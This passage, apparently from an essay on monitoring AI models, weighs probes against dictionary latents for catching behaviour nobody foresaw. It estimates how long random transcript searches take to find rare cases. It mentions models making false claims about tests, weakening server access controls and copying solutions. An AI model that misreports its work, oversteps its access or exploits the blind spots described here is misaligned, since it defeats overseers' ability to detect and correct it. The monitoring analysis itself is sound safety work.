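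The main loss from replacing latents with probes is the chance to detect behaviour that nobody has foreseen. A probe for false claims about tests isn't trained to respond when the model weakens the access controls on a server. It might respond by luck, as Anthropic's boredom probe did to a copied solution, but the company can't rely on that. A broad dictionary might contain a latent for the new behaviour, but it would help only if someone examined it.

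Regular searches with the dictionary reduce this loss, but they can take a long time to find rare behaviour. If the new behaviour occurs in one of every 20,000 transcripts and the company searches a random 5,000 each month, it has about a 22% chance of sampling a case in the first month and a 53% chance within three months. Reviewers then have to notice the case and confirm it. Until they have labelled enough examples to train a new probe, the company has to monitor the behaviour by other means, perhaps with the latent that first revealed it.
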